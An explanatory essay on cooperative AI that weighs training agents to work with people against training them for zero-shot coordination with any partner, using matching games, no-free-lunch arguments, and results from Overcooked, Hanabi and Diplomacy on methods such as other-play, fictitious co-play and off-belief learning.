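# Human compatibility or coordination with any partner: which target for cooperative AI is better posed?

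## Cooperating with a partner one has never met

Cooperative AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies agents working with others towards a shared goal. An agent here is any program that observes a situation and acts in it, such as a video game character or the software that drives a car. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions over a very large number of simulated rounds and shifting towards the ones that earned reward. They need partners to practise with, but these are rarely the partners they will work with later. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of self-driving cars from several manufacturers, which meet in unfamiliar traffic every day although the manufacturers had no chance to coordinate beforehand. Self-driving cars also share the roads with human drivers.

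A designer can aim for such an agent to succeed with any possible partner or with the people it will actually meet. Researchers disagree about which target is better posed, and much of their disagreement appears even in a game with two players and two actions.

### A matching game

In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same reward, so no player can gain at a teammate's expense. A strategy, usually called a policy in machine-learning papers, is a rule that maps what a player has seen so far to an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on roughly the smallest common-payoff game. Two players each pick A or B without seeing the other's pick. If the picks match, both get 1; otherwise both get 0. In *Convention for One*, O'Connor (2026) interprets the players as two drivers choosing a side of the road. They want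 to choose the same side and care much less which side it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises Lewis's idea of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Each American driver has a reason to keep right because the others do, though keeping left would have worked just as well. Everyone keeping right and everyone keeping left are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no driver does better by switching alone, and the payoffs favour neither. A driver who knew the rules of the game perfectly but nothing about the other drivers would have no basis for choosing a side, but could choose easily after watching the road for a minute.

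Now let a program learn the game by self-play, the standard method, in which copies of one agent fill both seats. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average score when player 1 follows strategy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. Self-play searches for the pair of strategies that makes J largest. At first the agent picks at random. By luck it picks A slightly more often, so A matches slightly more often and earns slightly more, and training pushes the agent further towards A until it picks nothing else. A second run of the same program, with a different random seed (the number that fixes the program's chance events), drifts to B in the same way. Pairing the finished agents gives these scores:

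| | Run 1 (always A) | Run 2 (always B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (always A)** | 1 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (always B)** | 0 | 1 |

The self-play scores, on the diagonal, are both perfect. The other two cells show cross-play, the score of an agent with a partner it did not train with. These two runs differ only in their seed, so this is inter-seed cross-play, and here it is zero. Over many runs, half of them ending on A, the average would be about one half. That average would not show that every pairing either works completely or fails completely.

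Both agents have learned the game adequately but lack information about their partners. The notion of a best response makes this exact. Suppose the agent will meet partners who pick A with probability p. Picking A then scores p on average and picking B scores 1 − p, so A is the best response whenever p is above one half. On a road where 95 per cent of drivers choose A, the agent from run 1 scores 0.95 and the agent from run 2 scores 0.05. In general, the best response to a partner distribution (the probabilities of meeting each possible partner strategy) is the strategy π with the highest average J(π, σ) over partner strategies σ drawn from that distribution. At p = ½ the definition does not single out a strategy, because A, B and a coin toss all score one half.

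### Why competition is easier

Self-play became known for its success in games between opponents. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's game theory course slides put such games at the opposite end of a spectrum from pure coordination. Their example is matching pennies, which differs from the driving game only in that one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. A player who chooses by tossing a coin breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows about the coin.

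The coin toss is a minimax strategy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a strategy. In a balanced game, it ensures that the player does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, attribute the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker to this guarantee. A sound self-play algorithm converges to a minimax strategy, so the guarantee covers human opponents the program has never seen. If there are several minimax strategies, it doesn't matter which one the program finds. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, note that the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so each player can follow its half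 of a different equilibrium without doing worse. The table above shows the result when two players do this in a matching game.

The matching game also has a worst-case strategy: an agent that tosses a coin scores one half on average with every partner. But this guarantee is much less useful than the one in matching pennies. There, the amount a player can guarantee is also the most it can expect against a competent opponent, so it loses nothing against such an opponent by playing safe. In the matching game, a player could score 1, but no strategy guarantees more than one half with every partner, because favoring A raises the score with partners who pick A and lowers it with partners who pick B.

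A program that overestimates the other player can score higher than it planned for in a competitive game, but in a cooperative game it can end up with the worst outcome. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees in which a program moves first and a person second. In the competitive tree, the program plans for the worst and takes the branch where a good opponent would hold it to 3 points. The person blunders, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the program aims for the best joint result, worth 8 points, assuming that the person will do the same. The person takes the wrong branch, and the team gets 1, the lowest possible score.

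Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play would lack the guarantee in cooperative games even with infinite compute and memory, because a complex task allows arbitrarily many conventions and people may use only a few of them. In their example, agents that invented a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

The limits of self-play are less sharp in practice than in theory. It has also worked in six-player poker, which falls outside the two-player theorem but is still highly adversarial. Mixed teams of people and programs have done well in the video games Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, which looks like a counterexample. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the programs' individual skill may explain these results, with coordination adding little. That seems plausible, but a win rate alone cannot separate the effects of skill and coordination.

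### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two research programmes study cooperation between strangers, and they differ mainly in who the strangers are.

The older problem is ad hoc teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests whether language models can collaborate without prior arrangement, traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and the formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. Stone's group asked for an agent that can collaborate "efficiently and robustly" with teammates it has not known before. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the problem: the agent has not coordinated with its teammates in advance, it can change their behavior only through its own play, and everyone shares a common objective. None of these assumptions restricts where the teammates come from, so they may be hand-written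 programs, agents trained by some other method, or people.

Zero-shot coordination is narrower. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers who must build agents separately. The designers may agree on a learning method but not on the strategies it produces, and the finished agents meet once, with no time to adjust. The test partner is therefore an agent someone else optimised for the same kind of meeting. In experiments it is usually another run of the same method, which is why inter-seed cross-play became the standard score.

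Papers use the term "zero-shot coordination" inconsistently. Mirsky and colleagues class it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. *CooT* (2025), which presents a method for adapting to new partners from a few rounds of play, defines it by the agent's not adapting during the task. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) keeps the score for partners trained by the same method and adds one for partners trained by a different algorithm. The type of partner matters most when choosing between human compatibility and coordination with any partner, because an agent that scores well with one kind of unfamiliar partner may not score well with another.

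In the matching game, if every run of a training method settles on B, the method gets a perfect inter-seed cross-play score of 1, but its agents score 0 with a population of people who pick A. Hu and colleagues offer cross-play as an easily measured proxy for success with people, reasoning that agents that cannot work with agents from other runs of the same method are unlikely to work with anyone else. This is a sensible way to filter out bad methods, but a high score shows only that the runs agree with each other. Even a low score is stronger evidence against the method than against any individual agent, because if half the runs settle on A, each of those agents will do perfectly well with people who pick A.

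### Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy

Three games supply much of the evidence on this question.

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery gives both cooks 20 points. They have a fixed time to deliver as many soups as they can, so they do badly if they block each other or both go to fetch the same thing.

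Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build five coloured stacks, each from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token from a limited supply to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. The game ends if the team plays three cards wrongly. Under the published rules the team then scores zero, but many researchers let it keep its points, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

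Hints are too scarce to identify every card, so good teams rely on conventions. For instance, a hint about a red card may also mean "play it now". Programs invent conventions too, and the failure seen in the matching game also occurs in Hanabi, on a larger scale. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one self-play method, varying only the seed and the shape of the neural network. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

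Bard and colleagues found the same collapse among agents trained with one learning method. But agents trained with a second method, Rainbow, reached nearly the same strategy on every run, possibly because they remembered only the last action and so had fewer conventions available to them. How much separate runs disagree therefore depends on the training method as well as the game.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each commanding a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by holding 18. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously, and a unit can add its strength to another player's attack or defence. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how players in the version without messages, known as no-press, signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance.

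Diplomacy allows a direct comparison between zero-sum play and play that requires cooperation, because researchers have used both the seven-player game and a two-player, zero-sum version. The seven-player game is not a common-payoff game, since allies eventually compete for the same supply centres. The agent DORA, trained by self-play without human data, was superhuman in the two-player version. Bakhtin and colleagues report that in the seven-player game it did very well among copies of itself and poorly with anyone else.

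The rules of each game fix the payoffs but not the distribution of partners, so the designer has to choose one. Giving every possible partner equal probability does not help in the matching game, because p is then ½ and all strategies score the same, a simple no-free-lunch result. In a game with less symmetrical payoffs, equal probabilities can favour some strategies, but these are the ones that suit a partner who acts at random. Methods such as other-play and off-belief learning use no human data and try to avoid arbitrary conventions. The remaining option is to specify a population of people and aim for human compatibility, which means a high score with partners drawn from that population.

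## The case for making people the target

The two-action matching game contains the main argument for human compatibility. If partners are equally likely to pick A or B, nothing the agent does changes its average score. The same is true with more actions, and even when the agent has many rounds to study its partner.

### Averaging over every partner

Let the two players pick from N actions, scoring 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A deterministic partner always picks the same action, so there are N such partners. The agent may randomise. Write q₁, q₂, …, q_N for the probabilities with which it picks each action. With the partner who always picks action k, it scores q_k on average, so its average over all N partners is

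(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N = 1/N,

because the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that always picks the first action scores 1/N, and so does one that rolls an N-sided die.

Excluding bad partners doesn't help. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for ad hoc teamwork, describes the teammates in that field as "competent yet unknown". But all N partners in the matching game are competent, since each scores 1 with the right counterpart.

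### Why more rounds do not help

The result also holds when the players meet repeatedly and see each other's picks after every round. The partner's strategy is then a rule that gives an action for each possible history of play. If every such rule is equally likely, a partner who has picked A ten times is no more likely to pick it on the next round, even though anyone who had watched those picks would expect A again.

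With two actions and two rounds, the partner's rule has three entries: its first pick, its second pick if the agent opened with A, and its second pick if the agent opened with B. There are therefore eight possible rules. Suppose both players open with A. Four of the rules fit what the agent has seen. Two of them give A as the partner's next pick and two give B, so the agent has an even chance of matching in the second round whatever it does.

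*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count for a learner that has seen some values of an unknown function and must predict another. Here, the function's input is a history and its value is an action. If there are n possible histories and the partner has shown its response to m of them, N^(n−m) rules remain possible. Of these rules, N^(n−m−1), or a fraction 1/N, choose any given action at the next history. The next history is always new because it is a round longer than the last. Every strategy therefore has an expected score of T/N over T rounds.

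If a partner has picked A a hundred times in a row, an average that weights every possible partner rule equally still gives "always A" the same weight as "A for a hundred rounds, then B". The agent therefore can't use those hundred choices to predict round 101.

Practice with other partners fails for the same reason. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the proof to a learner that has solved many earlier problems. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the earlier ones give no information about the next. An agent trained on a large and varied set of partners therefore needs some assumption connecting the new partner to the old ones. In *Few-Shot Teamwork*, Fosong, Rahman and colleagues (2022) study agents that must join new teammates on a new task. They assume that some skills from the old tasks stay useful, and they cite the no-free-lunch theorems to explain why they need such an assumption.

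The even average is a strange thing to care about, though. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone predicting, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty. Across the eight possible sequences of breakfasts, each of the 128 possible prediction rules gets all three days right in one sequence, two days right in three sequences, one day right in three sequences, and no days right in one. The rules tie only because the comparison weights the eight sequences equally, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. No population of real partners fits that assumption; drivers, for example, do not choose their behaviour at random at every junction.

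A weaker result doesn't need the even weighting and supports the argument better. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that for every learning algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. The same is true of agents and partners. For any agent, there is a possible partner that picks, at every history, the action the agent is least likely to pick there. The agent matches this partner at most 1/N of the time, but because the partner follows a definite rule, an agent built for it would match in every round. So no agent does well with every partner that some agent could do well with, and a designer has to decide which partners matter more.

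### Fixing the partner distribution

If the designer specifies a partner distribution H and asks for the best response to it, each strategy has a single score, its average over partners drawn from H. The problem is then well posed, which here means only that its statement determines which of two agents is better. In a game with finitely many rounds and actions, a best response also exists, because there are only finitely many deterministic strategies and at least one must have the highest average. Randomising among them cannot do better, since the result is an average of their scores.

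Fixing H also removes the second player from the problem. To the agent, a partner who follows a fixed rule is part of the environment, like a pot that takes 20 time steps to cook. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), which is about modelling people from small amounts of data, explains how to combine the partner's choices with the rules of the game to get the probability of each next state. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in which the current state and the agent's action determine those probabilities. Carroll and colleagues did this in Overcooked by fitting a model to recorded human play, using it as the second cook, and training their agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

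When H contains many kinds of partner, the partner's strategy is a hidden state that the agent can only infer from what happens. *RecBayes* (2025) describes a common way to handle this in ad hoc teamwork. The agent prepares a best response for each of K possible combinations of team and task and starts with a prior probability for each combination. It updates the probabilities after every observation and uses them to weight the prepared responses. The even average over all rules was also a prior, but under that prior no observation could change the forecast of the next move.

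Suppose there are four actions, A to D, and people in a population pick them 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the time. The best response is to pick A every time, which scores 0.60, compared with the average of 0.25 that any strategy scores across all four deterministic partners. An agent that imitated people by picking each action as often as they do would score 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42. The best response to people can therefore be quite unlike their own behaviour, since they pick something other than A 40 per cent of the time.

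Adding a second round shows that H has to describe whole strategies. If each person sticks with their first pick, the agent can open with A and then copy its partner's first pick, for an expected total of 1.60 out of 2. If people pick afresh each round, the best it can expect is 1.20. The two populations are identical in round one, so the designer could not tell from a survey of first picks which one the agent will face.

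### What a sample can and cannot settle

The designer does not know the figures 60, 20, 10 and 10 but can estimate them by watching people play. Hoeffding's inequality implies that a share estimated from independent observations of n people is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 300 people and ε = 0.1, this is 2e^(−6), or about 0.005. There are four shares, so the probability that all four estimates are within 0.1 of the true values is at least about 98 per cent. In that case, A's estimate is above 0.5 and B's is below 0.3, so the designer chooses A.

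The designer could make this decision with even fewer than 300 people. A leads B by 0.4, so the designer will choose correctly as long as every error is below 0.2, and by the same formula, 75 people are enough to ensure that with the same confidence. A designer aiming at "any partner" has no equivalent procedure, because there is no population to sample.

This game is tiny, and the numbers are much worse for larger ones. In a ten-round version, a deterministic strategy for the agent has to specify a pick for each of 349,525 possible histories of the partner's picks, so there are 4^349,525 such strategies. By the same argument, the designer would need a sample of about 24 million people to guarantee an estimate of every strategy's average score per round to within 0.1. Each person would also have to reveal a complete strategy, but a recorded game shows only one path through it. Practical methods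 need far less data because they assume that human behaviour is regular, for instance that people act alike in similar situations. These assumptions may be wrong, but they can be checked against real play.

Fixing H can make the problem well posed without making it easier to solve. A best response can be hard to find even when the partner is fully known. *JaxAHT* describes exact best responses as generally intractable in large games and estimates them by training an agent against each teammate. Training from scratch against a single teammate often underestimated the achievable score.

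### Joining a convention that already exists

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, argue for the same target based on how conventions work. Their agent joins a group that already has a convention, such as driving on one side of the road or speaking one language, and has to do well given that convention. The agent can't learn from self-play which convention the group follows, so Lerer and Peysakhovich give it a few observations, each pairing a situation with the action a group member took in it.

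There are too few observations to imitate. They are enough only because of an extra assumption, that the group is already playing an equilibrium. A designer could in principle list every equilibrium of the game and keep the one that fits the observations best. In a large game this is hopeless, so Lerer and Peysakhovich train the agent by self-play with an added term. It learns to maximise

expected reward + λ × (sum of log π(a | s) over the observed pairs of situation s and action a).

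The second term is the usual objective of behavioural cloning, and it grows as the agent gives more probability to what the group did. They set the weight λ to 1 in their experiments. The observations steer training towards the group's convention, and the agent learns through self-play how to act in situations the observations don't cover. They prove that starting from the observed actions never makes the group's equilibrium harder to reach and can make it easier. The proof applies to a simplified learning rule and to games in which each player gains more from a convention the more closely the other follows it.

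They tested the method in three small worlds. In a traffic game, ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination reached and losing 5 for hitting each other. Across 20 self-play runs, some groups settled on driving on the left and others on the right, and an agent trained in one convention did badly in a group that used the other. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough to guide a new agent to the convention its group used. Behavioural cloning from the same 20 observations could not produce a competent driver.

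The second world had a speaker who knew which of three landmarks was the goal and a listener who had to go there. The speaker could use 20 symbols, so there were 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible ways to name the landmarks. Speakers and listeners from separately trained pairs could not communicate. Cloning alone was enough to train a speaker, whose job is a simple lookup from goal to symbol, but it failed badly for the listener, who also has to navigate. Self-play with a modest number of observations worked for the listener too.

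The third was a stag hunt, in which two agents could collect plants worth 1 point each or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Pairs trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting is a waste of time unless the partner hunts too. Lerer and Peysakhovich created a hunting partner by altering the rewards, then trained a new agent under the original rewards with observations of that partner. With a moderate amount of data, the new agent often learned to hunt, and on average it outscored pairs that had trained together without observations. In this game, the observations led the agent to a better convention than self-play found alone.

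It makes sense that so few observations help so much, because an agent can learn most of what it needs to know about driving or navigating by itself in simulation. It needs data about the group only to settle the arbitrary part. Choosing between two sides of the road takes one bit of information, and choosing among 6,840 naming schemes takes just under 13.

The method needs observations that pair each action with its situation. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, object that for real drivers the situation might include the view in the mirror and the driver's mental workload. A French driver in England manages without such records by noticing that everyone keeps left. Their version adds a list of actions without the situations that prompted them, and trains a second network to tell the agent's actions from the group's while the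 agent learns to make them hard to tell apart. Knowing how often the group takes each action rules out many strategies. With four situations and two actions, for example, only six of the 16 deterministic strategies use each action half the time. With the added list, the method worked with as few as two or three paired observations. Tucker and colleagues point out that the list can mislead the agent if it is too short to reflect what the group usually does.

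The partners in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments were trained programs that had already settled into an equilibrium, so the assumption that partners play an equilibrium held by construction. Carroll and colleagues dropped this assumption because people make mistakes and don't always agree on a convention. They used human data only to model the partner, then trained the agent to do as well as possible with that model. On a road where 5 per cent of drivers drift out of lane, for example, an agent that expects an equilibrium has no reason to leave room for them, but one that responds optimally to the actual drivers leaves room.

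### People as the partners in use

The formal argument so far does not require H to consist of people, and the reason for choosing them is practical. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to choose test partners in Hanabi. One is to assemble a diverse set, so that the test does not favour any particular agent. The other is to use strategies that are valuable in themselves, and they consider human strategies the natural choice because of their "real-world relevance".

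Researchers who work on zero-shot coordination make a similar argument, which is a substantial concession from the general side of the debate. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) note that many papers test agents with unfamiliar partners made by varying the seed, the network or the algorithm. They object that neither the variety nor the novelty of these partners shows that they resemble the ones an agent will meet in the world. A hundred bots can differ in every way the experimenter thought of and still include none that plays like a regular at a Hanabi club. In their own tests with outside partners, Chirra and colleagues used only Hanabi bots that play as people do.

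Chirra and colleagues also point out that people often agree on conventions before they start. Hanabi players publish guides to interpreting hints, and footballers decide who will go in goal. In the researchers' experiments, agents built with a written description of human players' conventions did better than existing zero-shot methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions. Written conventions give a designer information about H that would take many recorded games to extract.

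### What the argument leaves open

People are not the only escape from the no-free-lunch result. In the one-round game, any unevenness in the partners' picks breaks the tie.

With more rounds, some uneven distributions still give every strategy the same average score. In the two-round game, if only the four rules in which the partner ignores the agent's first pick (playing AA, AB, BA or BB) can occur, and they are equally likely, every strategy still scores one half per round. Such distributions are rare. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all search algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when any two functions that are rearrangements of each other are equally likely, and that a randomly chosen distribution has probability zero of meeting this condition. But even when strategies do differ, the best one may gain very little.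 If people picked the four actions 26, 25, 25 and 24 per cent of the time, the best response would score 0.26.

Almost any specific population therefore gives a well-posed problem. It could be one manufacturer's delivery robots or, as in zero-shot coordination, the agents that a single training method produces. Ad hoc teamwork also uses a distribution in practice. *JaxAHT* defines the objective as the average score over a set of test teammates, giving each the same weight "per common practice". This is very different from weighting every possible partner equally, and the objective depends mostly on which teammates are chosen for the set.

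In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) mainly object that the prior over training partners is "often neglected". An agent that is to cooperate with new partners needs both a diverse pool of partners to train with and a prior over that pool. Training on one fixed prior only ensures that the agent is the best for that prior. Their alternative, minimax-Bayes, trains the agent while an adversary keeps shifting the prior towards the partners with whom the agent does worst. The resulting agent has a guaranteed minimum score for every mixture of partners in the pool. In their experiments, which included a cooking task, it was more robust than agents trained by self-play or as a best response to equally weighted partners.

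In the four-action game, the worst prior is the uniform one, and the minimax agent picks at random, scoring 0.25 with every partner. The best response to the human population scores 0.60 on average but 0 with the 40 per cent who don't pick A. Which is better depends on the task. Villin and colleagues recommend protecting against the worst case in tasks such as surgery, where a score below some threshold would be unacceptable. An agent can be called "human-compatible" because its average score with people is high, even if it fails with a large minority of them. Minimax-Bayes also requires specifying the partners, because its guarantee covers only mixtures of those in the pool.

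A designer could also assume that partners follow simple rules, without specifying a population of partners. Ebtekar and colleagues defend roughly this kind of prior for prediction in general, giving more weight to rules that a short program can express. It works well for a partner who has picked A a hundred times, since "always A" is a shorter program than one that switches to B in round 101. It is much less useful at a first meeting, where "always A" and "always B" are about equally short. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a predictor can beat their ideal one only to the extent that it already contains extra information about the data, and that no algorithm can generate such information. Which side of the road people use is such information, so the designer has to observe people to learn it.

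People have an advantage over an arbitrary population as a target because they had habits before the agent existed, designers can observe those habits, and in many applications people are the partners the agent will have. Where the partners are mainly other programs, the same reasoning supports sampling those programs.

The reasoning also works only if someone can define the population. If a designer pools American and British drivers in equal numbers, half of them keep right, so every strategy scores the same and the designer again has no basis for choosing a side, even though each population is perfectly predictable on its own. The agent needs to know which country it is in, and human populations divide along many lines that are less visible than a border.

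The population also has to stay roughly the same after the designer samples it. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and 5 per cent of people later change their strategy, the average score of any fixed agent moves by at most 0.05. The best agent for the old population therefore scores at most 0.10 below the best agent for the new one. Small changes are tolerable, but this calculation doesn't limit how many people will change their strategy once they start playing with the agent.

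## The case for methods that need no human data

A designer who trains an agent on human play has to decide whose play to record, record it, and record more when people's habits change. An agent that worked with a wide enough range of partners would need no human data, because that range would include people.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues, described two ways to train a cooperative agent when he commented on *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) in the *Alignment Newsletter* in November 2021. The first is to train on the task of interest, which in Overcooked means cooking with people or with models of people. The second is to train a more robust agent on a more general task that "hopefully includes the actual task within it". Shah compared this to language, where a researcher can train a model on examples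 of one task, or pretrain it on internet text and then prompt it to do the task.

Shah thought recent years had shown the power of the general approach but did not consider the question settled, because it is often hard to get a general system to do the particular task one wants. For example, an Overcooked agent trained without human data will not learn the quirks of human players, which an agent trained on human data could in theory exploit. Shah added that a designer can combine the approaches by training on the general task and then fine-tuning on the specific one. The parallel with language models supports generality better than it supports doing without human data, since those models are trained on internet text, which is an enormous record of human behaviour.

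Strouse and colleagues give cost and privacy as reasons to avoid human data. Cost was hardly an obstacle in Overcooked, where they cloned human play from 25 recorded games, but those games covered only five kitchens, with five games in each. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, argue that agents in real applications will face unfamiliar users and unfamiliar environments at the same time. They train a population of self-play agents across many computer-generated environments, then train a new agent to cooperate with that population. Their method did better than the others they compared. A designer who relied on human data would need recordings from each new environment, or some reason to think that people's habits carry over.

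The general approach also does well in the matching game if partners meet repeatedly. Suppose that 95 per cent of people always pick A, the rest always pick B, and each pair plays 100 rounds. An agent given these figures can open with A and then copy its partner's last pick, for an average of 99.95 points. An agent with no human data that has learned to copy by practising with consistent partners matches half the time in the first round and always after that, for an average of 99.5, so human data adds less than half a point. An agent that is given the majority's choice but cannot adapt averages only 95. The argument is weaker where a first mistake means a head-on collision, or where it takes a long time to work out what a partner is doing.

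### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues train an adaptable agent of this kind with a two-stage method they call fictitious co-play. They first train 32 agents by self-play, changing only the random seed, and save three versions of each: untrained, at half its final reward, and fully trained. Different seeds lead to different conventions, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners.

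They then freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent as the best response to the whole pool. The partners can no longer change, so the new agent has to adapt to them. For example, two cooks who meet can pass each other on either side. An agent trained only with itself needs to know only one way of passing, but an agent trained with the pool has to notice which way its partner is going.

Training with less skilled partners mattered most. With a behavioural clone of human players, the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, while a version trained only with fully trained agents delivered 4.7. With partners who acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the design of the partners' networks did not improve on the full method. These results suggest that much of what an agent needs to cook with people is the ability to keep working when its partner is slow or unhelpful, which has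 little to do with conventions. The method also outperformed training with a human model when Strouse and colleagues tested both with people.

Like Carroll and colleagues' method, fictitious co-play still trains a best response to a distribution of partners. It replaces the sample of people with the designer's guess that people resemble something in the pool. But a half-trained network may imitate a beginner poorly, and more variety does not always help. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that methods which diversify the training partners often fail to generalise reliably to new ones. They instead block off some of the game's states during training, which exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner.

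### Other-play

Hu and colleagues introduced other-play together with the problem of zero-shot coordination. Other-play changes the objective that self-play maximises, and they explain it with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The players cannot agree on names for the levers, so nothing distinguishes the nine that are worth 1.

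As in the matching game, self-play arbitrarily settles on one of the best options, so agents from different runs score an average of 1/9, or about 0.11, when paired. If both players pull the tenth lever, they score 0.9 every time.

Other-play finds the tenth lever by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Where self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), other-play maximises

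the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after the relabelling. If both strategies pull the same 1-point lever, relabelling moves the partner's pull to a random one of the nine, and the average is 0.11. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so pulling it still scores 0.9.

In a larger game, the designer uses an ordinary learning algorithm but gives each player a random relabelling at the start of every training game. The symmetries of Hanabi are the 120 ways to rearrange its five colours. An agent can no longer learn that a hint about the fifth colour means "discard your first card", because its partner may see that colour as the second or third.

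Other-play raised the cross-play score of Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agents to predict whether each card was playable raised it to 17.65 alone and to 22.07 when combined with other-play. The designer has to supply the game's symmetries, and other-play removes only the conventions that depend on them. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are rearranged.

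Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with other-play and 9.15 with self-play. The sample is small, but 15 of the 20 comparisons on matched decks favoured other-play and three favoured self-play.

### Off-belief learning

Conventions in Hanabi give a hint meaning beyond its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls that literal content grounded information, and its method starts by training an agent to rely only on this information.

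The designer picks a fixed base policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. The agent then learns a new policy π₁ on the assumption that π₀ chose every past action and that π₁ will choose every future one. At each turn it values a possible action a at

Q(a) = the average of (reward for a + later score if everyone follows π₁),

taken over the hidden states that would be likely if π₀ had produced the game so far. Actions with a higher Q get a higher probability. A random player's choice of hint does not depend on the cards, so the agent learns only the hint's literal content. But it expects its partner to act sensibly on that content, so it still has a reason to give useful hints.

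Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game with a gain of 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and gain half a point.

Self-play agents use the lamp as a code, on for one animal and off for the other. Different runs can settle on opposite codes, so when Alice and Bob come from different runs, they score +10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the lamp as if Alice had acted at random, so he learns nothing about the animal from it. A guess is then worth zero on average, and he takes the half point instead. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the lamp, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5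 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes the barrier and every pairing scores 5.

The assumption that a partner's moves are random is deliberately false, since the partner is following π₁. But it lets Hu and colleagues prove that, in games where players take turns, the same base policy leads to the same π₁ on every run. They then bring conventions back one level at a time, using the policy from each level as the base policy for the next. A level-2 agent assumes that past hints came from someone trying to be helpful, so it can infer that a hint probably concerns a useful card.

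These are their average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column uses a behavioural clone of people who played on a website.

| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

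Level 1 scores almost 21 points without conventions. It has a lower cross-play score than other-play but works better with the clone. The other-play agents all used number hints to tell a partner to play a card, so their conventions matched, but they scored only 4.05 with an agent that used colour hints for this. Off-belief learning still loses about seven points when the clone replaces an agent from another run. The clone probably causes some of that loss, since a team of three clones scored only 17.46.

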